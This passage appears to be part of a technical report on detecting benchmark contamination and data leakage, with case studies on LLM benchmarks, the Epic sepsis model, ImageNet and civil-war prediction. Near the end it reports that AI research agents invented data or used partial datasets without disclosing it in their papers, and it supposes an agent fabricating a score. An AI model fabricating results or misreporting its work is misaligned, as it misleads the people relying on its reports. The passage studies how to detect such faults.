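Testing the same model on new questions of the same kind is more informative than re-running the benchmark. The best-known early example is GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 arithmetic problems that Scale AI had people write in 2024 to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. In the final version of the study, accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral model families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about as well on both sets. A model whose accuracy does not drop may still have seen the old questions, but its score evidently does not depend on having seen them.

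New questions stay new only until developers next collect training text. Some benchmarks therefore keep adding questions and record when each one appeared. LiveCodeBench does this with problems from programming contests, so a checker can limit scoring to problems published after a model's training data ended.

Kocyigit and Yildirim knew which of their models were contaminated, so their experiment shows how to interpret the results. As new questions they used GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. When they trained models to imitate worked solutions, the contaminated versions did better than the clean ones on GSM8K but hardly at all on GSM-Plus, so the advantage was almost entirely memorization. When they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, the contaminated versions also led on GSM-Plus, though by less than on GSM8K, so some of what they gained from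 the leaked questions carried over to other problems. Contamination can therefore raise a score partly by improving the model, but the score on new questions is the better estimate of *θ*, the model's performance in use.

### Why new questions need a matched control

A lower score on new questions doesn't prove contamination, because the new questions may simply be harder. That is one explanation for the lower scores on a second test set for the image benchmark ImageNet. Let *m* be the points a model gains from having seen the old questions, and *d* the points it loses because the new ones are harder. Then, apart from chance,

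old score − new score = *m* + *d*

One model's drop in score from the old questions to the new ones gives only the sum of *m*, the points due to contamination, and *d*, the points due to harder questions. A second model that cannot have seen the old questions has *m* = 0, so its drop measures *d*. For example, if the suspect model falls from 80% to 68% and the clean model from 70% to 64%, difficulty accounts for 6 points of the suspect model's drop and contamination for the other 6. This assumes that the harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points.

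When no clean model exists, a checker can instead pair each old question with a new one of similar difficulty, so that *d* is close to zero. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified. It paired each benchmark task with a bug repair that came from the same software project but was not in SWE-bench. The two repairs had to be at most a year apart, and they could differ by at most one in the number of files changed and by at most 200 words in the length of their descriptions. The researchers chose the 199 pairs before they saw any model's answers.

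The models read a bug description and predicted which files the repair had changed, naming up to three. They had no access to the code or the web, so a model that did much better on the benchmark's bugs than on their partners might have been remembering them. But many descriptions mention the file by name, 31.7% in the benchmark and 28.6% among the partners. Yang and colleagues removed the 98 pairs in which either description did so, and one more pair because both of its repairs concerned the same bug, which left 100 pairs.

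| Model | Benchmark bugs | Matched bugs | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | +10 (−3 to +23) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | +7 (−7 to +21) |

Both models scored higher on the benchmark, but both intervals include zero, so the result is inconclusive. By a rough calculation, a study would need about 350 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of ten points. The screening halved the number of pairs, so all 500 tasks in the benchmark would yield only about 250.

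Even a clear gap would have been hard to interpret, because the matching left two opposing biases. OpenAI had selected the benchmark's tasks for their clear descriptions, which could raise scores on them without any contamination. The matched bugs were also public and all predate the end of GPT-4.1's training data, so the model may have seen them too, in which case the gap would understate the effect of memory. The ideal comparison would use bugs that were unpublished when the model was trained, but for older projects such bugs will differ from the benchmark's in date and perhaps in difficulty.

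Yang and colleagues also examined nine set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on public benchmarks. For each one, they asked whether the answers could have reached the model in training, whether the agent could look them up during the test, and whether the test software revealed them. They could not rule out any of these in any set-up, partly because they never counted missing evidence as proof of safety. They confirmed leaks in four set-ups, all through the test software, and one of those was in an older version. For SWE-bench, they tried 40 web searches on 20 tasks, and seven led directly to the solution.

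### Detecting contamination without new questions

If a model's training data are public, a checker can search them for the benchmark's text, as researchers did for StarCoder-7B. Most developers keep at least part of their training data private, so the alternative is a membership test, which examines a model's behaviour for signs that it was trained on a particular item.

*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents such a test for multiple-choice questions. Four answer options can appear in 24 orders without changing the question's meaning. A model that has memorised a question should assign a higher probability to the original order than to the other 23. To measure the test's accuracy, the researchers trained Llama 2 on 500 questions from the English benchmark MMLU and used the test to tell them apart from 500 others, where guessing would be right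 half the time. They did the same with Qwen2 and the Chinese benchmark CMMLU.

| Times the model saw each question | Option order in training | Llama 2 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | 71.0% | 60.3% |
| 5 | Known | 88.6% | 96.6% |
| 1 | Unknown | about 51% | about 50% |
| 10 | Unknown | up to 80.3% | up to 84.8% |

The detector works well on questions that a model has seen many times in their original form. It does no better than chance when the model saw each question only once and the options may have been reordered. It also seems to raise too many false alarms. For an unseen question, the original order should rank first by chance about once in 24 times, or 4%. The published figures imply that the detector flagged about 20% of the supposedly unseen MMLU questions after one round of training. Perhaps the original order often reads more naturally. Llama 2 may also have been trained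 on some of those questions before the experiment, in which case some of the flags were correct.

For programming benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues train a stand-in model on part of a benchmark and record how its answers to those problems differ from its answers to the rest. Their detector then looks for the same differences in the suspected model, such as unusually high pass rates or close resemblance to the reference solutions. It found more than 65% of the 108 APPS problems known to be in StarCoder's training data. That figure covers only leaked problems, so it doesn't measure how often the detector wrongly reports a leak. An older method, based on how predictable a model's own code is to that model, was right only 40–50% of the time.

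Detection is even weaker for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that most existing detectors performed close to chance on such models when they were heavily contaminated.

Verbatim recall, the sign that OpenAI looked for, is stronger evidence. A model that recites a long, distinctive repair has almost certainly seen it, but one that fails to may still have seen it, and automatic scoring can miss partial recall. Yang and colleagues gave two models a bug description and the name of the changed file, asked for the key lines of the repair, and used a program to check the answers for exact matches. Two of the researchers also read a sample of the answers and found five that showed knowledge of the specific repair. The program had flagged only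 one of those five, along with two answers that showed no such knowledge. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from this test about whether the models remembered the repairs.

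## Which new data expose which error?

Scoring the frozen model on fresh data exposes most kinds of leakage, but re-running the whole pipeline on those data can repeat the mistake and inflate the score again. Target leakage can go undetected in both tests because the new records usually also contain the input that reveals the target. A lower score does not prove leakage, since a sound model also loses accuracy when the new cases are harder or come from a different population.

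### Two ways to use new data

In the simulation with 50 cases and 5,000 random inputs, the flawed pipeline chooses 100 inputs before it cross-validates. It reports an error rate of about 3%, although no model can have a true error rate below 50%. Suppose a checker collects 50 new cases of the same kind.

One option is to run the whole pipeline on the new cases. The code ranks the 5,000 inputs again and keeps the 100 that best match the new labels. On average, only two of these were among the 100 chosen the first time, but the pipeline has again chosen them with the help of cases that it later holds out. The error is again about 3%.

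The other option is to freeze the classifier after fitting it on the original 50 cases, with the 100 inputs chosen there, and use it to label the new cases. Those inputs have no relation to the new labels, so the error is about 50%. With 50 new cases, chance would seldom move the error outside 36–64%, which is well above 3%.

In the earlier notation, running the pipeline on new data *D*′ computes *S*(*D*′, *c*, *s*). The flaw remains because it is in the code *c*, which has not changed. Scoring the frozen model on *D*′ instead estimates *θ*, that model's performance on new cases.

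The same distinction matters for replication in the National Academies' sense. Fifty teams that each ran the flawed pipeline on their own 50 cases would all report error rates far below 50%, and their agreement would look like a successful replication.

A frozen model includes everything the pipeline fitted: the chosen inputs, the averages used to fill in missing values, the scaling constants and the cut-off for raising an alarm. Recalculating the scaling on the new cases re-runs part of the pipeline. Five-fold cross-validation produces five models, so there is no single one to freeze. The usual solution is to fit a final model on all the original cases before looking at the new ones.

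### Eight errors and seven tests

The table shows which tests should expose which errors. "Yes" means a large error should cause a clear mismatch or a clear drop in score, and "No" means the score should stay about the same. A new seed changes the random numbers used in fitting but keeps the same test rows. The tests in the two split columns move rows between training and test data but keep the steps in the same order. The entries are deductions from how each error arises, not the results of one experiment.

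| Error | Same seed | New seed | New random split | Split by group or date | Whole pipeline on new data | Frozen model on newly extracted records | Frozen model on inputs saved before the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | Yes | If large | If large | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Target leakage | No | No | No | No | No | Seldom | If early enough |
| Duplicate cases | No | No | Sometimes | By group | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
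| Shared patients or users | No | No | No | By group | No | If people are new | If people are new |
| Preprocessing leakage | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training on the future | No | No | No | By date | No | If later | Yes |
| Benchmark contamination | No | No | No | By date | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Test-set reuse | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |

A faithful re-run is the best test for a fabricated number, and new data make the result harder to interpret. If an agent invents an AUC of 0.90 and the frozen model reaches 0.70 on new patients, the checker cannot tell whether the agent invented the number, the pipeline leaked data or the patients changed. If the agent had happened to invent 0.70, the new data would seem to confirm it.

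Random splits do not expose patient overlap between training and test data because they scatter each patient's records across both. If each patient has four records and 70% of all records go into training, about 97% of test records come from a patient who also has records in training. The percentage stays the same with a new random split or when the pipeline is re-run on new patients. Splitting by patient reduces it to zero. Testing a frozen model on new records exposes the overlap only if those records come from new people, as they do in BaitBench's hidden test set.

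It is harder to predict whether new data will expose leakage from duplicates. If the training and test files share records, as in SARCOS, drawing both sets from only one of the files removes that overlap. But if a hospital's software exports every visit twice, each random split will put some visits in both the training and test sets, and a new export will contain duplicates too.

A split by group or date does not expose preprocessing leakage if the pipeline still chooses its inputs from the whole table before it splits, because that choice uses the test rows, whichever rows those are. An independent split exposes the leak because it comes before any fitting. To make one, the checker has to change the order of the steps as well as the assignment of the rows.

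If a model was trained on records from after its test cases, it must be tested on records later than all its training data to expose the error. Suppose an agent shuffled records from 2018 to 2021 and trained a model on most of them. More records from 2019 would be cases the model has never seen, but it would still have learned from 2020 and 2021. Inputs that a hospital saves after the model is final are necessarily later than the training data.

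Running the whole pipeline on new data normally exposes benchmark contamination, which is unusual among these errors. The agent's code did not create the leak, so it cannot repeat it. The base model has learned the old questions, which does not help it answer questions written after it was trained. The exception is an agent that adds the test file to its own training data, because its code would do the same with a new test file. For a benchmark, the equivalent of an input saved before the outcome is a question recorded before it had an answer, such as a report of a bug that no one has fixed yet.

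New data expose test-set reuse only if the code does not repeat the search. A pipeline that tries 200 models on the test set and reports the best will find another lucky winner on a new test set. If the repository contains only the winning settings, their score should fall on new data. A new random split of the same data is a weaker check. If each test set holds 30% of the rows, about 30% of the new test rows were also in the old test set and helped to pick the winner. A new seed removes only the luck that came from the choice of seed.

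### Why target leakage survives fresh records

Target leakage is in a column, so it remains however the rows are split between training and test data. The next extract from the same database will contain that column too. For example, a table that a hospital extracts after discharge records mechanical ventilation, the revealing input in the COVID-19 example, for both last year's patients and this year's, so a frozen model can use it in both. The same was true of the blood-pressure drugs in the Maine study.

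The drop can be larger if the new records come from a place with different recording practices. If a hospital records ventilation in another column, or not at all, the model would lose that input. The table entry is therefore "Seldom" rather than "No", but a checker cannot rely on the new data happening to differ in this way.

A more dependable test uses the inputs as they stood at the time of prediction. In a silent run, the frozen model scores real patients as they arrive, and the software stores each score without showing it to clinicians. The ventilation field is still empty for patients who will later need ventilation, so the model has to score them without it. The checker then waits for the outcomes, which would take a year for the hypertension model.

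### The Epic sepsis model

Storing predictions before the outcome is not enough if people have already begun to act on that outcome. The best-known example is a model for sepsis, a severe response to infection that can make organs fail. Epic Systems, an American health-records software company, released the model's first version in 2018. The model calculated a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour throughout a patient's stay, and its inputs included antibiotics. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

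Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

The University of Michigan's article on the study, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, attributes much of the difference to definitions. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition his team considered less useful. The drop from Epic's figures cannot be used to measure leakage, because the study changed the hospital, the definition of sepsis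 and the rule for which scores count.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) separated these causes in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* by keeping the hospital, the model and the definition the same and changing only which predictions counted. Their data covered 77,582 stays at Michigan, 3,766 (4.9%) of them with sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis.

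| Predictions that count | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.62 is close to the 0.63 from 2021. According to the university's article, the earlier team removed scores produced after a clinician had intervened, but Kamran and colleagues describe the earlier test as ending at the onset of sepsis. The similarity of the two figures supports their description.

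The gap between onset and treatment is large because clinicians usually act before the patient meets the formal criteria. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a sign of treatment came first. In the survey *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3, a standard definition. A score stored hours before the official outcome can therefore already reflect a clinician's suspicion.

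Whether that counts as leakage depends on what the model is claimed to do. An antibiotic order is a real input available at prediction time, so a provenance check like LeakBench's would accept it if the prediction time were any moment before onset. But it is a leak if the model is supposed to warn clinicians about cases they have not yet noticed. Kamran and colleagues take that view and call the problem label leakage.

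Only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from the leak. Earlier predictions also use less data. The typical sepsis patient's record contained 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To estimate this effect, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used information such as vital signs, nursing scores and age, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If predicting earlier also accounts for 0.09 of the Epic model's fall of 0.15, its reliance on treatment accounts for the remaining 0.06 or so.

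The scoring method may have lowered both results. Each patient was assigned their highest score from the period that counted, and patients without sepsis typically stayed for days, which gave them more chances of a high score. This could explain why an AUC was slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Later tests of the second version

These results are for the original version. Epic released a new one in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. In August 2025, the company counted 95 healthcare organisations using the new version and more than 100 still using the original.

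*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for predictions made before the onset of sepsis, and between 0.80 and 0.90 for those made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. This was a drop of one to three points in each health system, compared with 15 for the original model in the Michigan study, so the new model seems to depend much less on signs that treatment has begun.

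The study has two limits that matter for leakage. Its definition of sepsis requires both a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out untreated cases. Clinicians also saw the new model's alerts, which may have led them to order the cultures and antibiotics that define a case. The rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the hospitals adopted the model, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

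A silent run, in which the model scores visits without showing clinicians the results, avoids the second problem. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) trained the second version on about 250,000 visits from early 2023, froze it, and then ran it silently on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in 2024. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions of sepsis.

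Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss when they counted only predictions from before treatment. Yet in one of their own results, the AUC fell to 0.75 for predictions before the first lactate order. The AUPRC rose at the same time, from 0.24 to 0.38, whereas removing a leak should lower both. A more likely explanation than a leak is that the restriction left a group of patients in which sepsis was more common, which makes precision easier to achieve but the patients harder to tell apart.

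### A fall without leakage: ImageNet's second test set

ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, that researchers have used since about 2010 to compare image-recognition models. By 2019 they had tuned models against the same 50,000 test images for years, and many suspected that this reuse had inflated the scores. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set of 10,000 new photographs. Like the original team, they took the photographs from Flickr and paid online workers to check the labels.

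Every model scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could not explain these drops, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by only about one point in either direction. The remaining explanations were that models had adapted to the old images or that the new images were harder.

One model's scores cannot separate these causes, but Recht and colleagues had dozens of models from different years. Their accuracies lay close to a straight line:

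new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 60% on the old images would score about 46% on the new ones, a drop of 14 points, and a model that scored 80% would score about 69%, a drop of 11. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The later models dropped least, although they owed more to years of tuning and should have dropped most if test-set reuse had been the cause. The pattern was stronger on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images, where the newest model lost 3 points and one of the oldest lost 12.5.

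This is good evidence against reuse as the main cause, but it does not rule out every form of reuse. Reuse could in theory have inflated all the scores by about the same amount, and the line would look the same.

A further experiment showed how much the choice of images matters. The researchers recorded each image's selection frequency, which is the share of workers who agreed that it showed the labelled object. They then drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates.

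| How the researchers chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for each image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All the images had correct labels, yet the choice among them changed accuracy by 14 points. The last row also shows that an easier test set can raise a sound model's score, so it could hide a small leak by offsetting the drop that the leak would otherwise cause.

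### Competing explanations for the ImageNet fall

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that matching the new test set to the original by selection frequency made it harder than the original, although similar frequencies should have meant similar difficulty. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so its measured frequency was partly luck. The Flickr candidates were on average less clear than ImageNet's images, which an earlier selection had filtered. If eight of ten workers accepted a Flickr candidate and eight of ten accepted an ImageNet image, the Flickr candidate was therefore more likely to be an unclear image with a lucky result.

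Their simplified model gives the size of this bias. It describes the true selection frequencies in the candidate pool by a curve whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*, and assumes that ImageNet's images follow a similar curve shifted towards clearer images. If *n* workers judge each image, the matched set is a mixture in which the share of images that behave like ImageNet's is

*n* / (*n* + *α* + *β*)

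With *α* = *β* = 2 and ten workers, that share is 10/14, or 71%, and the other 29% behave like ordinary candidates. With 40 workers the share would be 91%, so adding workers reduces the bias, but no finite number removes it.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the supposedly matched ones 80.7%. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point average fall remained unexplained. The same bias can affect any new test set matched to an old one on a noisy measure of difficulty.

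Others blame the scoring rule. ImageNet accepts one label per image, so a model that answers "desk" for a photograph of a desk and a lamp is marked wrong if the official label is "lamp". Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, found more than one valid label for about 48% of the new images and 16% of the originals. The 315 models they scored lost 6 to 14 points on the new images under the usual rule, but 0 to 6 under a rule that credits all valid labels.

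The difference between 48% and 16% may be partly an artefact of two separate projects relabelling the two sets. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier study that labelled 1,000 images from each set and found much closer figures, 34.4% and 30.0%. If those figures are more accurate, multiple labels explain less of the fall than they appear to under the new scoring rule.

The age of the images may also contribute. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) notes that all of the original images date from before 2012, while some of the new ones are from 2012 to 2014, when photo-sharing services such as Instagram grew quickly. The paper offers this as a conjecture and does not estimate the effect. None of these explanations involves leakage. They also overlap, since an image with several objects may also have a lower selection frequency, so their contributions cannot simply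 be added together.

### When the population changes

In medicine, new cases often differ from old ones more obviously than new photographs do. The original Epic model used one fixed formula everywhere. When Wong and colleagues ran it in the background at their four health systems, its AUC before the onset of sepsis ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Some of that spread may come from how early each hospital treats sepsis, but the patients differed too. The new version did better where more cases began outside hospital, and sepsis that begins during a stay is harder to predict.

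Even within one hospital group, the choice of patients can lower the AUC a lot. In the silent run, 68% of visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission. Few of these patients had sepsis, and most were easy to rank below those who did. The AUC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. If an agent reported the first figure and a checker tested the frozen model only on those admitted patients, the AUC would fall by 0.14 with the same model, hospitals and months, and without any new leak.

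A checker can use a second model as a control to distinguish a leak from a change in the patients, as with contaminated benchmarks. The control should be a simple model without access to the suspect input, like the comparison model in the Michigan study. If the agent's model drops in performance much more than the control, a leak is the more likely cause, although the agent's model may just be more sensitive to the change in patients.

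## Can leakage be found without new data?

A checker can find many leaks without collecting new cases, by reading the code, studying the records an agent leaves, or re-running the pipeline with one deliberate change. Two researchers found leaks in four published studies of civil war using only data the studies had released. But a checker cannot recognise target leakage without knowing what an input means and when it entered the record, and contamination in a base model may leave no trace in anything the checker can read.

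### Four leaks in civil-war prediction

Political scientists try to predict in which countries and years a civil war will break out. They long relied on logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. From 2016, several papers reported that more complex models, such as random forests, did far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in this literature and examined the 12 that predicted civil war, used a test set and shared their complete code and data. They found errors in four of the 12, the same four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression.

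The four studies were by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019), and Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019).

| Study | Leak | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | Filled gaps in the training and test data together | Complex model no better than logistic regression |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Trained and tested on a table with its gaps already filled | Complex models no better |
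| Wang | Cross-validated on the same filled table | Lead of complex models in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | Used inputs that record civil wars under other names | Complex model no better |

The first leak was severe because the test data were nearly empty. Kapoor and Narayanan (2021) report in *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, an earlier draft of their study, that over 95% of the test values were missing and that 70 of the 90 inputs had no test values. Muchlinski and colleagues filled these gaps with a procedure that used both the training rows and the labels of the test rows. A test row labelled "war" therefore tended to receive inputs typical of a war in the training data, and the model could predict the label from those inputs.

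The next two studies had the same problem because both took a table whose missing values Muchlinski's team had already filled in, and only then divided it into training and test data. Their agreement with the first study came from this shared mistake, so it was not independent support for complex models.

Kaufman, Kraft and Sen wrote mainly about forecasting the US Supreme Court and used civil war as a further example. Their civil war model used every column in a public dataset except the label as input. Several of those columns recorded civil wars as listed in other databases, which is target leakage. Without those columns, no model in the comparison beat a rule that repeats the previous year's outcome.

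If four errors fell at random among 12 papers, the chance of them landing on exactly these four would be 1 in 495. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that leaks add complicated patterns to the data, which flexible models can exploit but logistic regression cannot. Another possible reason is that surprising claims attract closer scrutiny.

The corrected scores may still be slightly too high. Both Wang and Kaufman's team had shuffled the years before cross-validation, so some models were trained on data from later years than the ones they were tested on. Experts disagree about how much this matters. Kapoor and Narayanan kept the shuffling in their main comparison so that the old and new scores covered the same wars.

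### Did re-running the code find these leaks?

Kapoor and Narayanan needed working code to demonstrate these leaks, but re-running the original code on the original data did not expose them. For three of the four studies, the differences from the reported results were extremely small. For Muchlinski's study, some scores differed substantially, but the models stayed in the same order, so the claim about which one was best would have passed this check.

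They found each leak by reading the code. With one exception, they did not run a paper's code if they saw no error in its text or code, so their count of four is a minimum. They conclude that neither reading the papers nor re-running the code would have exposed any of the four leaks.

Shared code still mattered a great deal because the researchers could read it to check for leakage. They could not do the same for three other papers on their list, which had not released complete code or data. Shared code also let them correct the flawed step and rerun the analysis on the same data, which showed how much the leak had changed the result.

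Reading a study and its code is not a reliable way to find leakage on its own. Two published critiques of Muchlinski's study missed the leak, and Wang, who wrote one of them, went on to reuse the affected table. Another paper in the review had more than 10,000 lines of code, far more than most peer reviewers have time to check.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form, the model info sheet, in which researchers must argue that the test data stayed separate at every step, that every input is legitimate, and that the test cases come from the population the claim is about. Reviewers then have specific statements to challenge. But researchers who have overlooked a leak may fill in the form wrongly, and nobody can verify their answers without the code and data.

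### Tracing test data with a program

Part of this reading can be automatic. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, present a program that looks for leaks in Jupyter notebooks, documents in which data scientists write code in short blocks. This is static analysis, which means that the program examines the code without running it. It works in four steps:

1. Follow each table from the line that loads it, through every change, to the lines that train or score a model.
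2. Classify each change. Converting a temperature to Celsius treats every row separately and is safe. Calculating an average or choosing the best inputs combines information from many rows, so it can carry information from test rows to training rows. Oversampling creates copies, which may end up on both sides of a later split.
3. Match each model with the data that trained it and the data that scored it.
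4. Compare these paths with three patterns: training and test data that share rows (train-test overlap), training data that have absorbed a result calculated partly from test rows (preprocessing leakage), and test data that the code uses for several scores, with no other data for a final one (test-set reuse).

One of the paper's examples contains all three faults. The code uses the whole table to pick the better half of the inputs, and then splits the table into training and test rows. It trains one model on the training rows and a second, by mistake, on the whole table. It scores both on the same test rows and keeps the one with the better score. The program finds the first fault by tracing the choice of inputs back to a table that included the test rows.

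To measure accuracy, the researchers checked 100 randomly chosen notebooks by hand. The program could analyse 94 of them. Of its 41 warnings, 40 were correct (97.6%), and it found 40 of the 59 leaks present (67.8%). The paper also reports an accuracy of 92.9% over 282 decisions, one for each type of leak in each notebook. That figure flatters the program, because one that never gave a warning would have scored 79%. The hand check also contained errors, and the researchers corrected their labels for seven notebooks after comparing them with the program's output.

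They then ran the program on 107,603 public notebooks from GitHub repositories created in September 2021. It reported at least one leak in 29.6% of them, with test-set reuse in 18.5%, preprocessing leakage in 12.3% and overlap in 6.5%. Even among tutorials, the rate was 16.2%. These notebooks date from before agents wrote much code. The true rate may have been higher, since the program missed about a third of the leaks in the hand-checked sample. But some warnings about reuse may be wrong because the final test took place outside the notebook.

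A warning also doesn't show that a score is badly inflated. When Yang and colleagues removed the leak from some of the notebooks, the accuracy often changed little or not at all.

The program cannot detect target leakage or related cases, because both depend on what the data mean. It treats a column that records civil wars like any other column. It can also lose track of a model that the code saves to a file and reloads, which caused three of the 19 misses. Saving and reloading the data can cause misses too, so an agent that prepares data in one script and trains a model in another could unintentionally hide a leak.

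### Finding a leak and repairing it

*LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) built this analysis into a popular program for writing Python code, where users can run it with one click. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to notebooks in another editor. Neither team measured its own tool's detection or false-alarm rates, and both rely on the accuracy figures from 2022.

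They add repairs. For preprocessing leakage, the tool moves the split above the step that caused the leak. The user must check the result. In the example Truong and colleagues print, the repaired code splits a table that it no longer creates, so it would stop with an error. The newer version can also pass the warning to a language model to generate a repair.

A program can detect test-set reuse in old code, but correcting the score requires cases that were not used to choose the model. The first version of the tool gives the reused test data a new name for each score and leaves a note asking the user to load new data. AlOmar and colleagues describe this repair as "simply a name change", which is misleading, since renaming the same rows does not make them new. The newer version inserts a line that loads a new test set, which the user has to supply.

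### Asking a language model to read the code

*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) checks code with language models instead of fixed rules. A large model first writes 66 questions, each about one kind of mistake, with examples of code that does and doesn't contain it. One question is whether the code calculates the averages or ranges used for scaling from data that include test rows. A small model with about 8 billion parameters then answers every question about a given file. The small model runs on a single graphics card, so private code can stay on site.

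Samsonau tested the tool on the notebooks that Yang and colleagues had labelled by hand:

| Tool | Type of leak | Warnings that were correct | Leaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-flow program (2022) | All three | 97.6% | 67.8% |
| scicode-lint (2026) | Preprocessing leakage | 65% | 100% |
| scicode-lint (2026) | Test-set reuse | 80% | 18% |
| scicode-lint (2026) | Train-test overlap | None given | 0% |

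The older program seldom gives a false alarm but misses many leaks. scicode-lint found every case of preprocessing leakage, with about one false alarm for every two correct warnings, but it was nearly useless for the other two types of leakage.

Its warnings were less reliable on code from published research. In 119 files from 38 papers, 62% of all warnings were correct, but only 5 of the 21 most serious warnings (24%), the group that includes data leakage, were. On files from a second set of papers, which had not been used to improve the questions, 54% of all warnings were correct. Another language model judged these warnings, so the percentages are uncertain. They are far below the tool's 97.7% accuracy on short files written to test it.

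The tool also reads one file at a time. Of 884 suitable files in the 38 repositories, only 119 (13%) contained a complete analysis that it could assess. Larger models can examine whole repositories, as ReAgent did in the audit of 96 agent-built projects. The low scores of scicode-lint therefore reflect a small model reading single files, and are a poor guide to what current models can find.

One problem it found is in a published program for generating speech, which accepts a random seed from the user but never applies it. Someone who re-ran the program with the same seed would get a different split of the data and no explanation.

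### A score that no honest model should beat

An agent's finished code often omits earlier failed attempts, but its logs may contain them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined the code and logs of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research projects and write papers. To rule out benchmark contamination, they invented a task in which a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", decides whether a row of coloured shapes should be labelled "accept" or "reject".

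They tested for leakage by making some of the labels wrong. In each run they flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the validation and test data, and in half of the runs they did the same in the training data. They did not tell the systems about the flips. Let *a* be the share of test cases that a model gets right under the true rule and *ε* (epsilon) the share of flipped labels. The model scores a point when it is right and the label is intact, or when it is wrong and the label is flipped, so its expected score is

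*a*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *a*)*ε*

With 20% of the labels flipped, a model that predicts every original label correctly scores 80%, and one that predicts 90% of them correctly scores 74%. The shapes don't indicate which labels the researchers flipped, so a score well above 80% means that the model has had access to the test labels or that the system has scored it on different data.

Each system completed 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, with 71% against a limit of 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times, with three scores of 100%. The researchers inspected the code and found no training on test data, the fault the method was designed to find, in any run. But the runs above the ceiling had a different serious fault. The systems had used only part of the dataset or had invented data, and the finished papers did not always disclose this.

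A score below the ceiling does not rule out leakage. Suppose a model has learned nothing about the rule but has memorised half of the test rows. It gets all of those right and guesses correctly on half of the others, so it scores 75%, below the 80% limit. Nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 60%, so this test alone could easily have missed a leak in them. The sample is also small. Zero cases in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 17% for each system, at the 95% confidence level.

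### Choosing results by their test scores

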